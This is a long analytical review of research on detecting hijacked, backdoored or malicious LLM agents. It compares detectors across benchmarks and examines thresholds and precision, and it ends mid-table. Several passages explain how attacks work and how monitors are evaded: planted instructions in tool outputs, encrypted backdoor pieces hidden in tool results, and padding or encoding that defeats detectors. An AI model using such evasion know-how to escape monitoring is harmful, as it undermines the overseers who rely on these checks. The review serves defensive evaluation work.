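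Part of SAIGuard's lead comes from how the defences respond to an attack and how its paper counts successful attacks. For memory attacks on PoisonRAG, SAIGuard's paper reports attack success rates of 39% to 40% against XG-Guard, BlindGuard and G-Safeguard. XG-Guard's own paper reports 2% to 6% on the same dataset. The two papers seem to count different agents. Most of SAIGuard's figures for memory attacks are multiples of 1/320, which fits 40 conversations with all eight agents counted, including the attackers. BlindGuard's and XG-Guard's figures mostly fit 60 conversations with only the five normal agents counted.

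This difference matters because three attackers make up 37.5% of a group of eight. BlindGuard, XG-Guard and G-Safeguard cut an attacker's links but leave it running, so it keeps giving malicious answers. If the count includes attackers, even perfect detection would leave the rate near 37.5%. SAIGuard replaces malicious prompts with harmless ones, which turns the attackers back into normal agents, and its rate is 3.4%. The lower rate is a benefit of how SAIGuard responds to attacks, but it doesn't show that SAIGuard detects them better.

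On PoisonRAG, 98.4% of the messages SAIGuard flagged were hazardous, and it flagged 99.0% of all hazardous messages. Without the simulated communication between agents, these figures were still 95.2% and 96.7%. G-Safeguard and XG-Guard also score about 99 on PoisonRAG, so in-distribution tests on this dataset make it hard to tell good detectors apart. SAIGuard's experiments vary the layout, the number of agents and the backbone model, but they don't test a detector on a dataset other than the one it was trained on.

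*INFA-Guard* introduces a supervised detector that distinguishes attackers from "infected" agents, which are normal agents the attackers have persuaded. When a defence dealt only with the original attackers, the attack success rate (ASR@3) was 30% higher for tool attacks and 11% higher for memory attacks than when it dealt with infected agents too. A detector can therefore find every original attacker and still miss infected agents that spread the attack.

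In the random layout with GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard lowered the attack success rate (ASR@3) for tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1%, while G-Safeguard lowered it to 13.1%. For memory attacks on PoisonRAG, INFA-Guard lowered the rate from 38.3% to 6.1%, and G-Safeguard lowered it to 18.0%. On GSM8K, the rate was 6.7% with either defense.

The paper credits INFA-Guard with strong "cross-scenario generalization", but it tests changes only in the group's layout, backbone model and size. The size test clearly shows transfer, because INFA-Guard was applied to larger groups without retraining. After three rounds, it reduced the attack success rate from 20.9% to 9.1% among 20 agents, and from 17.3% to 9.2% among 50.

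BlindGuard did well in large groups too. On PoisonRAG, it reduced the rate from 29.5% to 5.6% with 20 agents and from 20.9% to 3.8% with 50. But Miao and colleagues state that all their tests used exactly three attackers. If that includes these tests, attackers made up only 15% of the 20 agents and 6% of the 50. A smaller minority is easier to find by comparing agents with the rest of the group, so these tests may have been easier than the standard ones.

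### MAADBench and MAS-Guard

Ma and colleagues designed MAADBench, which contains no attacks, to test whether detectors can find agents' own mistakes. The agents work through a simulated escape room, in which each action is a small task, such as solving a mathematics problem, reading an instrument or choosing the next puzzle. The program that creates the room has the right answer to every task, so it can label each action as correct or anomalous without human help.

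Ma and colleagues evaluated detectors on part of the dataset, which has 17,180 labelled actions, 19.68% of them anomalous. They used 80% of this data for training and 20% for testing, with the same share of anomalies in each set, which makes the evaluation in-distribution. All five backbone models played the same 200 rooms, so unless the split keeps each room together, a detector could be tested on a task when its training data already included another model's attempt at it.

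Detectors without labels did poorly even under these favourable conditions. Ma and colleagues compared 25 methods, including general anomaly detectors, methods for graphs and language models acting as judges. They found that the methods relied heavily on labels and the performance gap between more and less supervised methods was about 1.5 times as large as in earlier research on tabular data. Performance also varied with the backbone model.

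This is a reason to be cautious about XG-Guard's near-perfect scores, although detecting mistakes is a different problem from detecting attacks. In the standard test bed, the three attackers pursue a goal that the other agents don't share. An agent that makes a mistake is still trying to do its job, so its output may look much like correct output. Depending on the backbone model, between 8% and 30% of the anomalous actions occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve, so these actions couldn't be detected from the final result alone.

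Another approach is to write down the rules for normal behaviour instead of learning them. In *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), developers describe each agent's role, the tools it may use, the kinds of message it may send and the agents it may contact. Ordinary code checks rules such as who may contact whom, and a language model with specially written prompts judges the content of messages. The system can allow an action, block it, ask the agent to reconsider or ask the user to confirm.

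Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks, four of them with multi-agent systems. It reduced the overall attack success rate by 71.5% to 86.3% compared with unprotected agents, depending on which of three language models the agents used. It did so without an unacceptable loss of performance on harmless tasks.

These results cover more kinds of attack than the standard test bed does, but they don't show that one configuration works everywhere. A coding agent wrote MAS-Guard's rules for each public benchmark after reading its documentation and a set of development examples, which were separate from the test examples but came from the same benchmark. The rules therefore drew on information about each benchmark that would not be available in a true cross-dataset evaluation.

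### Moving a backdoor detector to new tools

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* comes closest to putting in-distribution and cross-dataset tests side by side. In the attack it studies, a manager agent divides a task among three other agents. Four of their tools each secretly add one piece of an encrypted program to their normal output, so no single piece reveals the program. After the agents finish, a component outside the group collects the pieces, decrypts them and runs the program.

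The 2,082 runs use five language models. In 1,101 of them, the tools inserted no piece. They inserted pieces in the rest, and the attack failed in 553 runs and succeeded in 428. The main detector is supervised and reads each run as it unfolds. When training and test runs came from the same pool, it caught 99.5% of the successful attacks, usually very early, with a median of 12 steps left in runs that averaged 14. It gave false alarms on about 1% of the runs in which the tools inserted no piece.

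The runs use two sets of tools. With one, the agents query a database of employees, projects and salaries and get tables back. With the other, they look up weather, news and geographical information and get results in JSON, a structured text format. Training on one set and testing on the other changes the tasks, the tools and what normal output looks like, but not how the attack works.

The detector relied heavily on the length of the encrypted text and on its entropy, a measure of how random the characters look. These cues exist in both settings because encrypted text is long and random-looking whether it follows a table or a weather report. When the researchers removed these cues, the detector raised its alarms later and transfer between the two sets of tools became much harder. A language model fine-tuned on the raw text recovered part of the loss.

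An attacker could also remove these cues. To study this, the researchers built a second version of the attack that uses a reversible word code to make the hidden pieces stand out less. A detector that works on new tools because the attack always contains the same cues may fail once the attacker hides the program differently.

The study also tested existing monitors, including some that other researchers had trained on agents' behaviour. The monitors failed to distinguish successful attacks from safe runs. During these attacks, the agents behave normally and complete the user's task, because the encrypted text contains no instructions that they could follow. The evidence of the attack is in the tools' output, so a detector that models only normal agent behaviour could miss it even if its model were perfectly accurate.

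## What happens when the tools, the benchmark or the language model changes?

The backdoor study changed the tools but kept the attack the same. Other researchers have also changed the benchmark, the type of attack or the language model behind the agent. Most of their detectors read the tool calls of a single agent and learned from records labelled normal or malicious, so the results apply only by analogy to unsupervised detectors that monitor groups of agents, such as BlindGuard. A supervised detector can fail because it learned to recognise particular attacks. Unsupervised detectors don't train on attacks, but both kinds learn from the tools, wording and patterns of behaviour in their training records, which these experiments change.

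### Two benchmarks and six detectors

Mahmoud Abbasi, Juan Núñez and Amin Shahraki ran the most thorough of these tests in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They used two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo.

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes 12,536 synthetic records of agents doing email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. One language model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated all of them. In 5,536 records, the agent reads an instruction planted in a tool's output and acts on it, sometimes for only a step or two and sometimes after a delay. In 1,500 others, the agent reads a planted instruction and refuses it. Another 4,000 records are ordinary, and the last 1,500 are "hard negatives", which contain legitimate content that resembles an attack, such as an email with a security warning.

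AgentDojo's records come from real language models working in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Abbasi and colleagues used 392 normal runs and 2,294 runs in which the attacker achieved its goal, and set aside 4,987 in which the attack failed. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift.

They trained five detectors on labelled records:

- a behaviour model, which uses ten features that don't identify individual tools, such as the number of calls, the average length of the tools' outputs and the share of calls whose tool name contains a word like "send" or "delete";
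- a combined model, which adds the number of calls to each known tool;
- a sequence model, a recurrent neural network that reads the tool names in order as well as the ten features;
- a step-embedding model, which passes each step's tool name, arguments and output through a frozen text encoder;
- a word model, which uses the words and word pairs in the whole record, including any planted instruction.

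The step-embedding model follows a design that Pinjari and Saint-Germain published in *DriftNet* (2026). They had not released its code, so Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt it. On unseen AgentDrift tasks, the rebuilt version had an F1 score of 0.973, close to the published 0.983.

The sixth detector, AlignmentCheck, is a prompt from Meta's LlamaFirewall software. A language model uses it to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues didn't train it on either benchmark.

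### When the tools are new

New tasks alone made no clear difference in AgentDrift. The combined model's AUROC rose by 0.023 and the sequence model's fell by 0.020.

To isolate the effect of the tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid a random share of AgentDrift's 103 tool names at test time and changed nothing else. The table shows the AUROC for the smallest and largest shares hidden.

| Detector | All tools known | No tools known |
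|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Sequence model trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 |

The sequence model, which had the best in-distribution score of the three original detectors, became the worst as coverage fell. The combined model's AUROC declined gradually, from 0.853 at 78% coverage to 0.825 at 48% and 0.800 at 23%. Between 78% and 48% coverage, the sequence model lost its lead over the combined model, and the combined model lost its lead over the behaviour model. An operator who chose the sequence model for its in-distribution score would therefore have chosen badly once about half of the tools were new.

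Holding out a whole domain from training, which changes both the subject and all the tools, gave a similar result. The sequence model scored between 0.915 and 0.966 on the five domains when it had trained on them, and between 0.639 and 0.736 when it hadn't. The behaviour model's scores hardly changed.

### Why unknown tools do so much damage

Without the tool names, the detector has less information, but this alone can't explain why the sequence model does worse than the behaviour model. The sequence model still receives the same ten behavioural features, so it could do just as well if it ignored the tools.

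When every tool is unknown, the combined model's tool features add the same constant to every record's score, so the ranking depends on its behavioural features alone. But training fitted the weights of those features jointly with the weights of the tool counts. For example, if hijacked agents make more calls than normal ones, and most of the extra calls go to an email tool, the combined model may give most of the weight to email calls and very little to the total number of calls. If the email tool then gets a new name, the model can no longer count those calls and barely uses the total, whereas the behaviour model has learned to rely on the total.

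The sequence model has an input for "unknown tool" that training never fits. In held-out domains, this input raised the scores of harmless records. Their average score was 6.5 higher on the log-odds scale than that of harmless training records, compared with 0.5 higher in the ordinary test.

Abbasi and colleagues tested this explanation with dropout, giving each tool name a 20% chance of being replaced with "unknown" during training. This taught the sequence model how to treat an unknown tool without teaching it anything about the new ones. The drop in AUROC from full to zero coverage shrank from 0.26 to 0.15, so much of the original drop came from the model not having been trained on "unknown" rather than from missing information.

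This cause may matter less in other datasets. AgentDrift is an extreme case because no two of its domains share a tool. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the combined model didn't consistently score lower than the behaviour model.

BlindGuard and XG-Guard are more like the step-embedding model, because all three process text with a frozen encoder. On held-out domains, the step-embedding model scored between 0.904 and 0.959, and the word model scored at least 0.980. Using text as input seems to solve the problem of new tools, but BlindGuard and XG-Guard both failed on a new benchmark.

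### When the benchmark is new

The next table gives the AUROC on AgentDojo for detectors trained on AgentDrift and for the same kinds of detector trained on AgentDojo. The detectors trained on AgentDojo are within-target controls, tested on user tasks they hadn't seen in training.

| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
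| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding model | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance, and every difference between the two columns was statistically significant. The sequence, step-embedding and word models fail to transfer most clearly, because they do well when trained on the target. The behaviour model does only moderately well even then. In AgentDojo, the number of tool calls alone gives an AUROC of 0.675.

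New tool names can't fully explain why the behaviour model's AUROC was 0.830 on AgentDrift but 0.482 on AgentDojo. The model checks tool names only for words such as "send" or "delete", and its performance hardly changed when a whole AgentDrift domain was new to it.

One reason is that the behaviour model relied heavily on the length of the tools' outputs. In AgentDrift, outputs are shorter in hijacked records, even at harmless steps, which suggests that the difference comes from how Llama wrote the records. Without the two features that measure length, the model's AUROC on held-out domains fell by 0.11 to 0.22. In AgentDojo, outputs are slightly longer in hijacked runs than in normal ones, so treating short outputs as a sign of hijacking is misleading there.

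An attacker could also exploit this cue, because they write the planted text. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each output that contained a planted instruction, the share of hijacked records caught fell from 77% to 3% for the combined model and from 68% to zero for the sequence model. They didn't test whether agents would still obey the longer instructions.

### Templates and fixed attack strings

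Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested whether simple surface features were enough to solve the AgentDrift benchmark. A logistic regression on these features caught 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent obeyed the attacker until the end, but only 55.4% of all attacks. They concluded that a detector has to model the sequence of actions to solve the benchmark.

The word model's result contradicts this conclusion. The model has almost no information about the order of the agent's actions, yet its AUROC on AgentDrift is 0.999. Each type of record has its own template, which the model identifies from the words. Among the training records, for example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary ones, 85% of those in which the agent refused the planted instruction, and under 5% of the hijacked ones. Removing all digits barely changes the result, because many other words also differ between templates.

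The templates probably also explain why the word model did so well on held-out domains, since Llama generated the records for every domain. The step-embedding model may have benefited in the same way. If so, the results on held-out domains show that these detectors could recognise Llama's templates on a new subject, but don't establish that they could recognise a hijacked agent.

AgentDojo has an even simpler cue. At least one of five fixed attack strings appears in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the normal ones, so a rule that searches for these strings separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. The strings also appear in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed, so the rule can detect an attempted attack but can't reliably tell whether it succeeded.

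For this reason, the word model's 0.996 on AgentDojo doesn't prove that it learned what hijacked behaviour looks like. In another control, Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on attacker goals that were absent from their AgentDojo training data. The word model still scored 0.987 because the attack strings were the same. The behaviour, combined and sequence models, which don't use the text, scored only 0.645 to 0.719.

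### Which difference between the benchmarks is to blame?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of any one change because AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in their tools, tasks and attacks, in whether real agents produced the records, and in what counts as a hijack. AgentDrift labels a record as attacked if any action serves the attacker, while AgentDojo checks whether the attacker achieved its goal. Abbasi and colleagues also tested transfer in only one direction.

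The result also depends on which cases count as normal. With AgentDojo's failed attacks counted as normal, the detectors trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.57 and 0.65. Adding these cases made the overall ranking look better because the detectors gave failed attacks even lower anomaly scores than ordinary runs, not because they had become better at finding hijacked agents.

GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs, so its style might have distorted the comparison. But the combined model still scored only 0.486 after the researchers reweighted the hijacked runs to match the mix of language models in the normal ones, which rules out GPT-4o's style as the explanation for the low score.

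AlignmentCheck ranked cases well on AgentDojo without training on it, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. It sees the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tools' outputs, so it can't search those outputs for attack strings. These results suggest that learning from a single benchmark caused the failure, rather than the difficulty of the task.

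Meta evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck's AUROC was 0.856 with Llama and 0.817 with Claude, below the combined model's 0.879. AlignmentCheck also uses the meaning of the tool names, and its AUROC with Llama fell to 0.765 when Abbasi and colleagues hid every name. Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise too many false alarms to be useful, especially when attacks are rare.

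### When the language model is new

Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, studied agents with simulated backdoors, which make an agent leak data when a trigger appears. Some backdoors came from malicious examples in the agent's instructions, and others from compromised tools. Sanna collected 1,198 records from agents running on six language models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Half of the records for each model were normal.

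Sanna trained a separate detector for each of six language models, using 160 labelled records from that model, and tested each detector on all six. The detectors were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They used 51 features describing the timing and order of actions, tool use and the amount of data transferred. Average accuracy was 92.7% on the model a detector was trained on and 49.2% on the other five, where guessing would give 50%.

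A majority vote among the six detectors also suggests that they were guessing on unfamiliar models. Sanna reports that the vote was right 62.8% of the time. It would be right about 63% of the time if one detector were right 92.7% of the time, the other five guessed independently and ties were broken at random.

Another detector, trained on records from all six language models with the model's name as an extra feature, had an accuracy of 90.6%. Training on the same records without the name gave 89.8%, so almost all of the improvement came from having training records from every language model in the test. Neither result shows that a detector can handle a new language model. A better test would train the detector on records from five models and test it on the sixth.

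The exact figures are uncertain. Sanna describes test sets of 40 records per language model, which would make every accuracy a multiple of 2.5%, but the best result on another model is 54.0%, which is not. The detector for Llama 4 was also 100% accurate, although the normal and backdoored records look too similar for that. Their averages differed by at most about a third of a standard deviation on the best single feature for any model. Sanna attributes the high accuracy to the detector combining many weak signals, but it may also have used an accidental difference between the two sets of records.

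Sanna attributes the failure mainly to timing, which varied most between language models. But the models ran on different companies' servers, so the timing features may reflect hardware or network delays. Sanna acknowledges this problem but doesn't report results for a detector without the timing features, which would help test the explanation.

A detector can still work when the language model changes. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, and it still greatly reduced the spread of wrong answers among DeepSeek-V3 agents. G-Safeguard uses the text of the agents' messages and no timing data. The sharp drop in detection performance in Sanna's study may therefore depend on the features as much as on the change of language model.

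### Two detectors trained on normal records

Skynet and Trajectory Guard are closer to the unsupervised detectors in the multi-agent test bed because they learn from normal records. Neither was tested on normal records from a new source.

Skynet represents a run as a graph of steps. In training, it compares each normal run with altered copies that each break one rule of orderly work, for example by removing a handover or adding endless retries. It then groups the normal runs into 150 clusters and scores a new run by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. These centres stay fixed after training, so Skynet can't adapt to a new setting the way BlindGuard's comparison within a group can.

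In Skynet's tests, the normal runs came from ETO, a collection of records of single agents doing simulated household tasks, science experiments or online shopping. All the anomalies came from other benchmarks. On ATBench, the hardest of these, Skynet caught all 25 cases of malicious tool execution but only 74% of the 77 indirect prompt injections. *Skynet* notes that the detector most often missed the cases that most resemble normal runs.

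The other two benchmarks were easy for several methods. GUARDIAN, another graph-based detector, caught every anomaly in both but only 18% of those in ATBench. Perfect detection on the two easy benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of transfer. One of them, AgentErrorBench, partly checks whether a detector is only recognizing the source of a run, because some of its failures come from the same household and shopping environments as the normal runs. Skynet caught these failures too, although they came from different agents than the normal runs did.

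The paper argues that operators could reuse a trained Skynet on other agent systems without retraining it for each system's record format. Its experiments don't test this, because they include no normal runs from a second system.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a detector on 5,752 normal records from two datasets, Galileo and AgentAlign. The detector learns to match each task with the right sequence of steps and to reconstruct that sequence. But Advani chose its threshold using labelled examples, which were normal records and copies of them into which GPT-5 had inserted wrong steps.

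Trajectory Guard caught 91% of similar artificial anomalies in new records from the same two datasets. It also caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous records from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 multi-agent failure logs from the Who&When dataset. The Who&When result is especially relevant to multi-agent systems, although the logs record failed tasks, not attacks.

But neither outside dataset included normal records, so a detector that flagged every record from a new source would have had a 100% detection rate. The published precision and detection rate imply that the tested detector raised false alarms on about 5% of normal records in its own two datasets, but the rate could be much higher elsewhere.

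Advani reports that an earlier version of Trajectory Guard, which learned only to match tasks with steps, transferred badly between record formats. The final version is also reported to be less accurate on long records, partly because it reconstructs long normal sequences poorly. If records from a new source are longer, Trajectory Guard may flag them because of their length.

### Where detectors did transfer

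AgentRedGuard, a small text classifier that checks each tool response before the agent reads it, performed well against new types of attack. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, trained it on 660 malicious and 3,070 harmless responses from simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira.

The study covers three main types of attack: putting the attacker's link in the agent's answer to the user, changing the recipient of a message, and changing its content. Dingeto and Leeney trained three versions of the detector, each without one of these types, and tested each on the type it was missing.

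| Attack type absent from training | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Link in the answer | 127 of 146 (87.0%) |
| Changed content | 156 of 176 (88.6%) |
| Changed recipient | 276 of 338 (81.7%) |

AgentRedGuard caught at least 98.7% of each attack type when trained on all three, though on a smaller test set. Leaving a type out of training therefore made it worse at catching that type, but it was still useful. When trained only on attacks written by Claude models, it caught 85.5% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those written by Gemini 3 Flash. It also caught 132 of 133 attacks on four services that had no attacks in the training data.

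Attacks with different names may still be similar. Dingeto and Leeney write that the attacks share surface features, such as fake audit notices and official-sounding internet addresses. A classifier can learn these features from two types of attack and recognise them in a third. That would help against attackers who write this way, but not against an attack with different wording.

The evidence on normal data is also limited. AgentRedGuard flagged none of 110 harmless responses, but these came from the same collection as the harmless training responses, not from new services. Dingeto and Leeney don't report false alarm rates for the three versions that were each trained without one attack type. In a separate test, where attacks entered through one service and took effect in another, AgentRedGuard caught 88.2% of the attacks and flagged none of the 192 harmless responses from the same runs.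 Those runs used new tasks but the same simulated environment.

Four detectors trained by other groups did badly on the same attacks. Llama Guard 3 and PromptGuard 2 caught none of the 133 attacks from the held-out services, WildGuard caught 1.5%, and a detector from Protect AI caught 9.8%. Their developers hadn't trained them on instructions hidden in tool responses, and some had designed them for other purposes. AgentRedGuard's transfer within one benchmark therefore doesn't show that it would work on another group's benchmark.

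Dingeto and Leeney also show how misleading an in-distribution score can be. They trained a version of the detector that read the user's request as well as the tool's response, and it caught every attack without a false alarm. But when they paired harmless responses with requests from the attack scenarios, it flagged 80% of the harmless responses, because it had learned which requests belonged to the attack data.

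King and colleagues changed the agent's language model and its software together. Their detectors use kernel evidence, a record of the operations that an agent's tools request from the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting a server. Most also use the agent's messages and the descriptions of its tools. King and colleagues trained the detectors on 4,047 sessions of Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Claude Code, then tested them on 592 sessions of another language model, Devstral 2, running in a small program they wrote themselves. The test sessions included 208 normal ones, so this test covered new normal behaviour, unlike the tests of Skynet and Trajectory Guard.

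The table compares this test with one in which the agent stayed the same but the attack family was new. The values are average AUROCs.

| Detector | New attack family, same agent | Known attack family, new agent and software |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0.850 | 0.842 |
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables | 0.874 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-80B, given labelled examples | 0.810 | 0.998 |
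| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on kernel evidence | 0.922 | 0.849 |

Three of the four detectors still ranked sessions well after the agent and software changed. This is some of the best evidence of transfer, but the averages hide large differences between attacks. The fine-tuned Llama model had an AUROC of 1.000 for command injection and 0.605 for credential theft. No detector was both trained and tested on the new sessions for comparison, so those sessions may simply have been easier to classify. That could explain why Qwen did better on them than in the other test. King and colleagues also designed the attacks in both sets and used the same conventions for details such as fake credentials. No test combined a new attack family with a new agent.

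TabPFN failed for a reason much like the sequence model's untrained input. One of TabPFN's 86 features counts the temporary files a session uses. Claude Code routinely creates such files, so the count was above zero in every training session. The new program keeps its intermediate results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions. TabPFN's AUROC for credential theft fell to 0.418, below chance. XGBoost used the same features but was much less affected, with an AUROC of 0.718 on the same attacks.

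## If a detector still ranks cases well, are its alarms still usable?

Some of the detectors that King and colleagues applied to a new agent still ranked its sessions well. But operators act on alarms, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that the alarms are usable. The old threshold may not suit the new scores, and when attacks are rare, even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Most of the measurements again come from supervised detectors of single agents, but one of the clearest failures occurred in a multi-agent system.

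### How a threshold fails when the ranking doesn't

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the earlier example with five agents, the malicious ones scored 0.9 and 0.5 and the normal ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, so a threshold of 0.4 caught both attackers and wrongly flagged one normal agent. If every score is 0.25 higher on a new dataset, the AUROC is still 0.83, but the same threshold now flags all five agents.

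*When Agents Go Rogue* reports a failure of this kind. Its detector, AcMAS, averages the internal activations of normal agents and flags any agent whose activations are too far from that average. The researchers computed the average from normal CSQA conversations and tested the detector on InjecAgent and PoisonRAG. On both datasets, it flagged every normal agent until the researchers added normal conversations from the new dataset. They give no AUROC for this test, so it doesn't show whether the detector still ranked cases well.

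AcMAS can update its average during a conversation, using the agents it judged normal in the previous round. This can't help when AcMAS flags every agent, because it then has no normal agents to update from. The average comes only from normal agents, but the threshold depends on attack labels, because the researchers chose it by maximising F1 on labelled validation data.

### Precision when attacks are rare

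Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = *π*TPR / (*π*TPR + (1 − *π*)FPR)

Here *π* is the attack rate, the share of all cases that are attacks. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases that it flags. The numerator is the share of all cases that are correct alarms, and the denominator is the share that are alarms of any kind. AUROC doesn't depend on *π*, so it can't show how the share of alarms that are correct changes when attacks become rare.

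*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports detection and false-alarm rates for the combined model, which uses tool counts and behavioural features. Abbasi and colleagues set its threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked training records. On new AgentDrift records with familiar tools, the model had an AUROC of 0.879 and flagged 77.1% of the hijacked records and 19.2% of the others.

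Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions are hijacked, an attack rate of 2%. The detector catches about 15 of them and also flags about 188 of the 980 normal sessions. Its precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for each true one. To reach a precision of 0.5 at the same detection rate, the detector would need a false-positive rate below 1.6%.

The next table applies the formula to this detector and to the sequence model, which had an AUROC of 0.936, a detection rate of 0.682 and a false-positive rate of 0.045.

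| Attack rate | Precision, combined model | Precision, sequence model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.015 |

Published tests are closer to the top of this table than the bottom. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of each test set that contained both classes, and no evaluation varied that share. Nobody knows the share in a live system, so 2% is also an assumption.

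Detectors of malicious prompts also lose precision as attacks become rarer. According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the precision of one fine-tuned classifier would fall from 0.893 when 10% of inputs are injections to 0.431 at 1% and 0.070 at 0.1%.

In a more encouraging example from *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as a judge caught 95.4% of rogue agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. At the test set's rogue rate of 8.1%, about 60% of its alarms would be correct. If only 2% of agents were rogue, the same detection and false-positive rates would make only 26% of its alarms correct.

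### Which normal cases does the detector see?

The false-positive rate averages over different kinds of normal records. The combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary AgentDrift records but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless records that resemble attacks. Hard negatives made up about 27% of the normal test records.

With that mix, precision at a 2% attack rate is 0.076. It would be 0.117 if all the normal records were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. With the same detector and attack rate, the number of false alarms for each true one would therefore range from about 8 to 25. An office whose staff often email each other security warnings might get far more false alarms than one whose staff rarely do.

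Failed attacks also complicate the count. The combined model flagged 21.8% of the records in which an agent read a planted instruction and refused it. These alarms are false for an operator looking for hijacked agents, but might be useful to one looking for attempted attacks.

### Thresholds on held-out domains

These figures assume the false-positive rate stays the same after deployment. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a domain and all its tools, the combined model flagged 50% to 72% of the normal records, compared with 12% to 32% in the same domains when it had trained on them. Much of the increase came from the constant that unknown tools add to every score. That constant was between 1.65 and 1.90 in log-odds, enough to raise a 30% hijack probability to about 70%.

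The sequence model was less predictable. Abbasi and colleagues trained it several times with different random seeds, and the threshold failed for every seed in every held-out domain. But some versions raised too many alarms and others too few, so an operator couldn't correct for the error in advance.

Hiding some tool names during training helps when only the tool names change. As the share of known tools in AgentDrift fell from 100% to zero, the sequence model's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% for the version trained with some names hidden.

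Untrained inputs can't be the whole explanation, because the step-embedding model, which reads tool names as text, has none. It still ranked records well on the held-out domains, but its threshold failed in two different ways:

- In the medical, coding and web domains, harmless records scored 5 to 7 points higher on the log-odds scale than harmless training records. The false-positive rate rose from 0.1% in the ordinary test to 4.6%, 4.9% and 10.6%.
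- In banking and email, the detector caught only 34.5% and 62.0% of hijacked records, although its threshold was meant to catch 80%.

At a 2% attack rate, a false-positive rate of 10.6% limits precision to 0.16, even if the detector catches every attack. In the ordinary test, this detector's precision would have been above 0.9.

Changing the benchmark made the results even worse. On AgentDojo, the combined model trained on AgentDrift flagged 22.4% of normal runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. When the two rates are equal, precision equals the proportion of runs that are attacks, so an operator would do as well by inspecting runs at random.

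### Can an operator reset the threshold without labels?

A live system produces plenty of unlabelled records, so an operator could choose a new threshold that flags a fixed share of them. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled records from each held-out domain, setting the threshold so that the alarm rate matched the one in the ordinary test. The combined model's average false-positive rate fell from 50–72% without recalibration to 22–31% with it.

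In a later analysis that assumed a 2% attack rate, the sequence model caught only 12% to 27% of the hijacked records after recalibration. A new threshold limits the number of alarms but doesn't change the order of the scores, so if many harmless records score above the hijacked ones, they use up the permitted alarms.

*When Normality Shifts* (2026), a study of fake speech detection, shows a similar limit for a threshold based only on normal data, which is closer to how an unsupervised detector works. A threshold meant to flag 1% of genuine recordings flagged 0.61% of them in the original dataset and 20.2% in a later one. Recalibrating on unlabelled recordings brought the rate back to about 1%, but the paper concludes that the detector's model of genuine speech also needs updating.

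Resetting a threshold without labels has a more basic problem. If high scores become more common, the cause could be harmless change or an increase in attacks. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proves that no method can always distinguish the two from unlabelled data alone. If it must keep the false-positive rate at or below *α* under harmless change, then in the worst case it can catch at most this share of attacks:

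*α* / (*π* + *α*(1 − *π*))

For example, suppose an operator allows a false-positive rate of 10%, and 50 of 1,000 cases are attacks. In the worst case, the attacks look exactly like the most unusual 10% of the 950 normal cases, so 145 cases look alike. Since all 1,000 cases might be harmless, the detector can flag at most 100 of them, so it catches about 100/145, or 69%, of the attacks.

Attacks are easier to catch when they look less like unusual normal cases. Balachandran also tested a recalibration method on image, text and document data, where thresholds set on training data had given almost twice the intended false-positive rate. The method kept the rate at or below 10% in all 1,695 tests affected by drift. It typically caught about two thirds as many anomalies as an ideal threshold would have. None of these data came from language-model agents.

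### False alarms from language models acting as monitors

AlignmentCheck, the untrained monitor that ranked AgentDojo records well, has its own decision rule, which flags a whole record if the language model flags any step. Longer records therefore have more chances of a false alarm. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of harmless steps, independently of each other, the rule would flag 18% of harmless ten-step records.

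Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a commercial one, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The last column gives the precision at a 2% attack rate.

| Model and benchmark | Hijacked records flagged | Normal records flagged | Precision |
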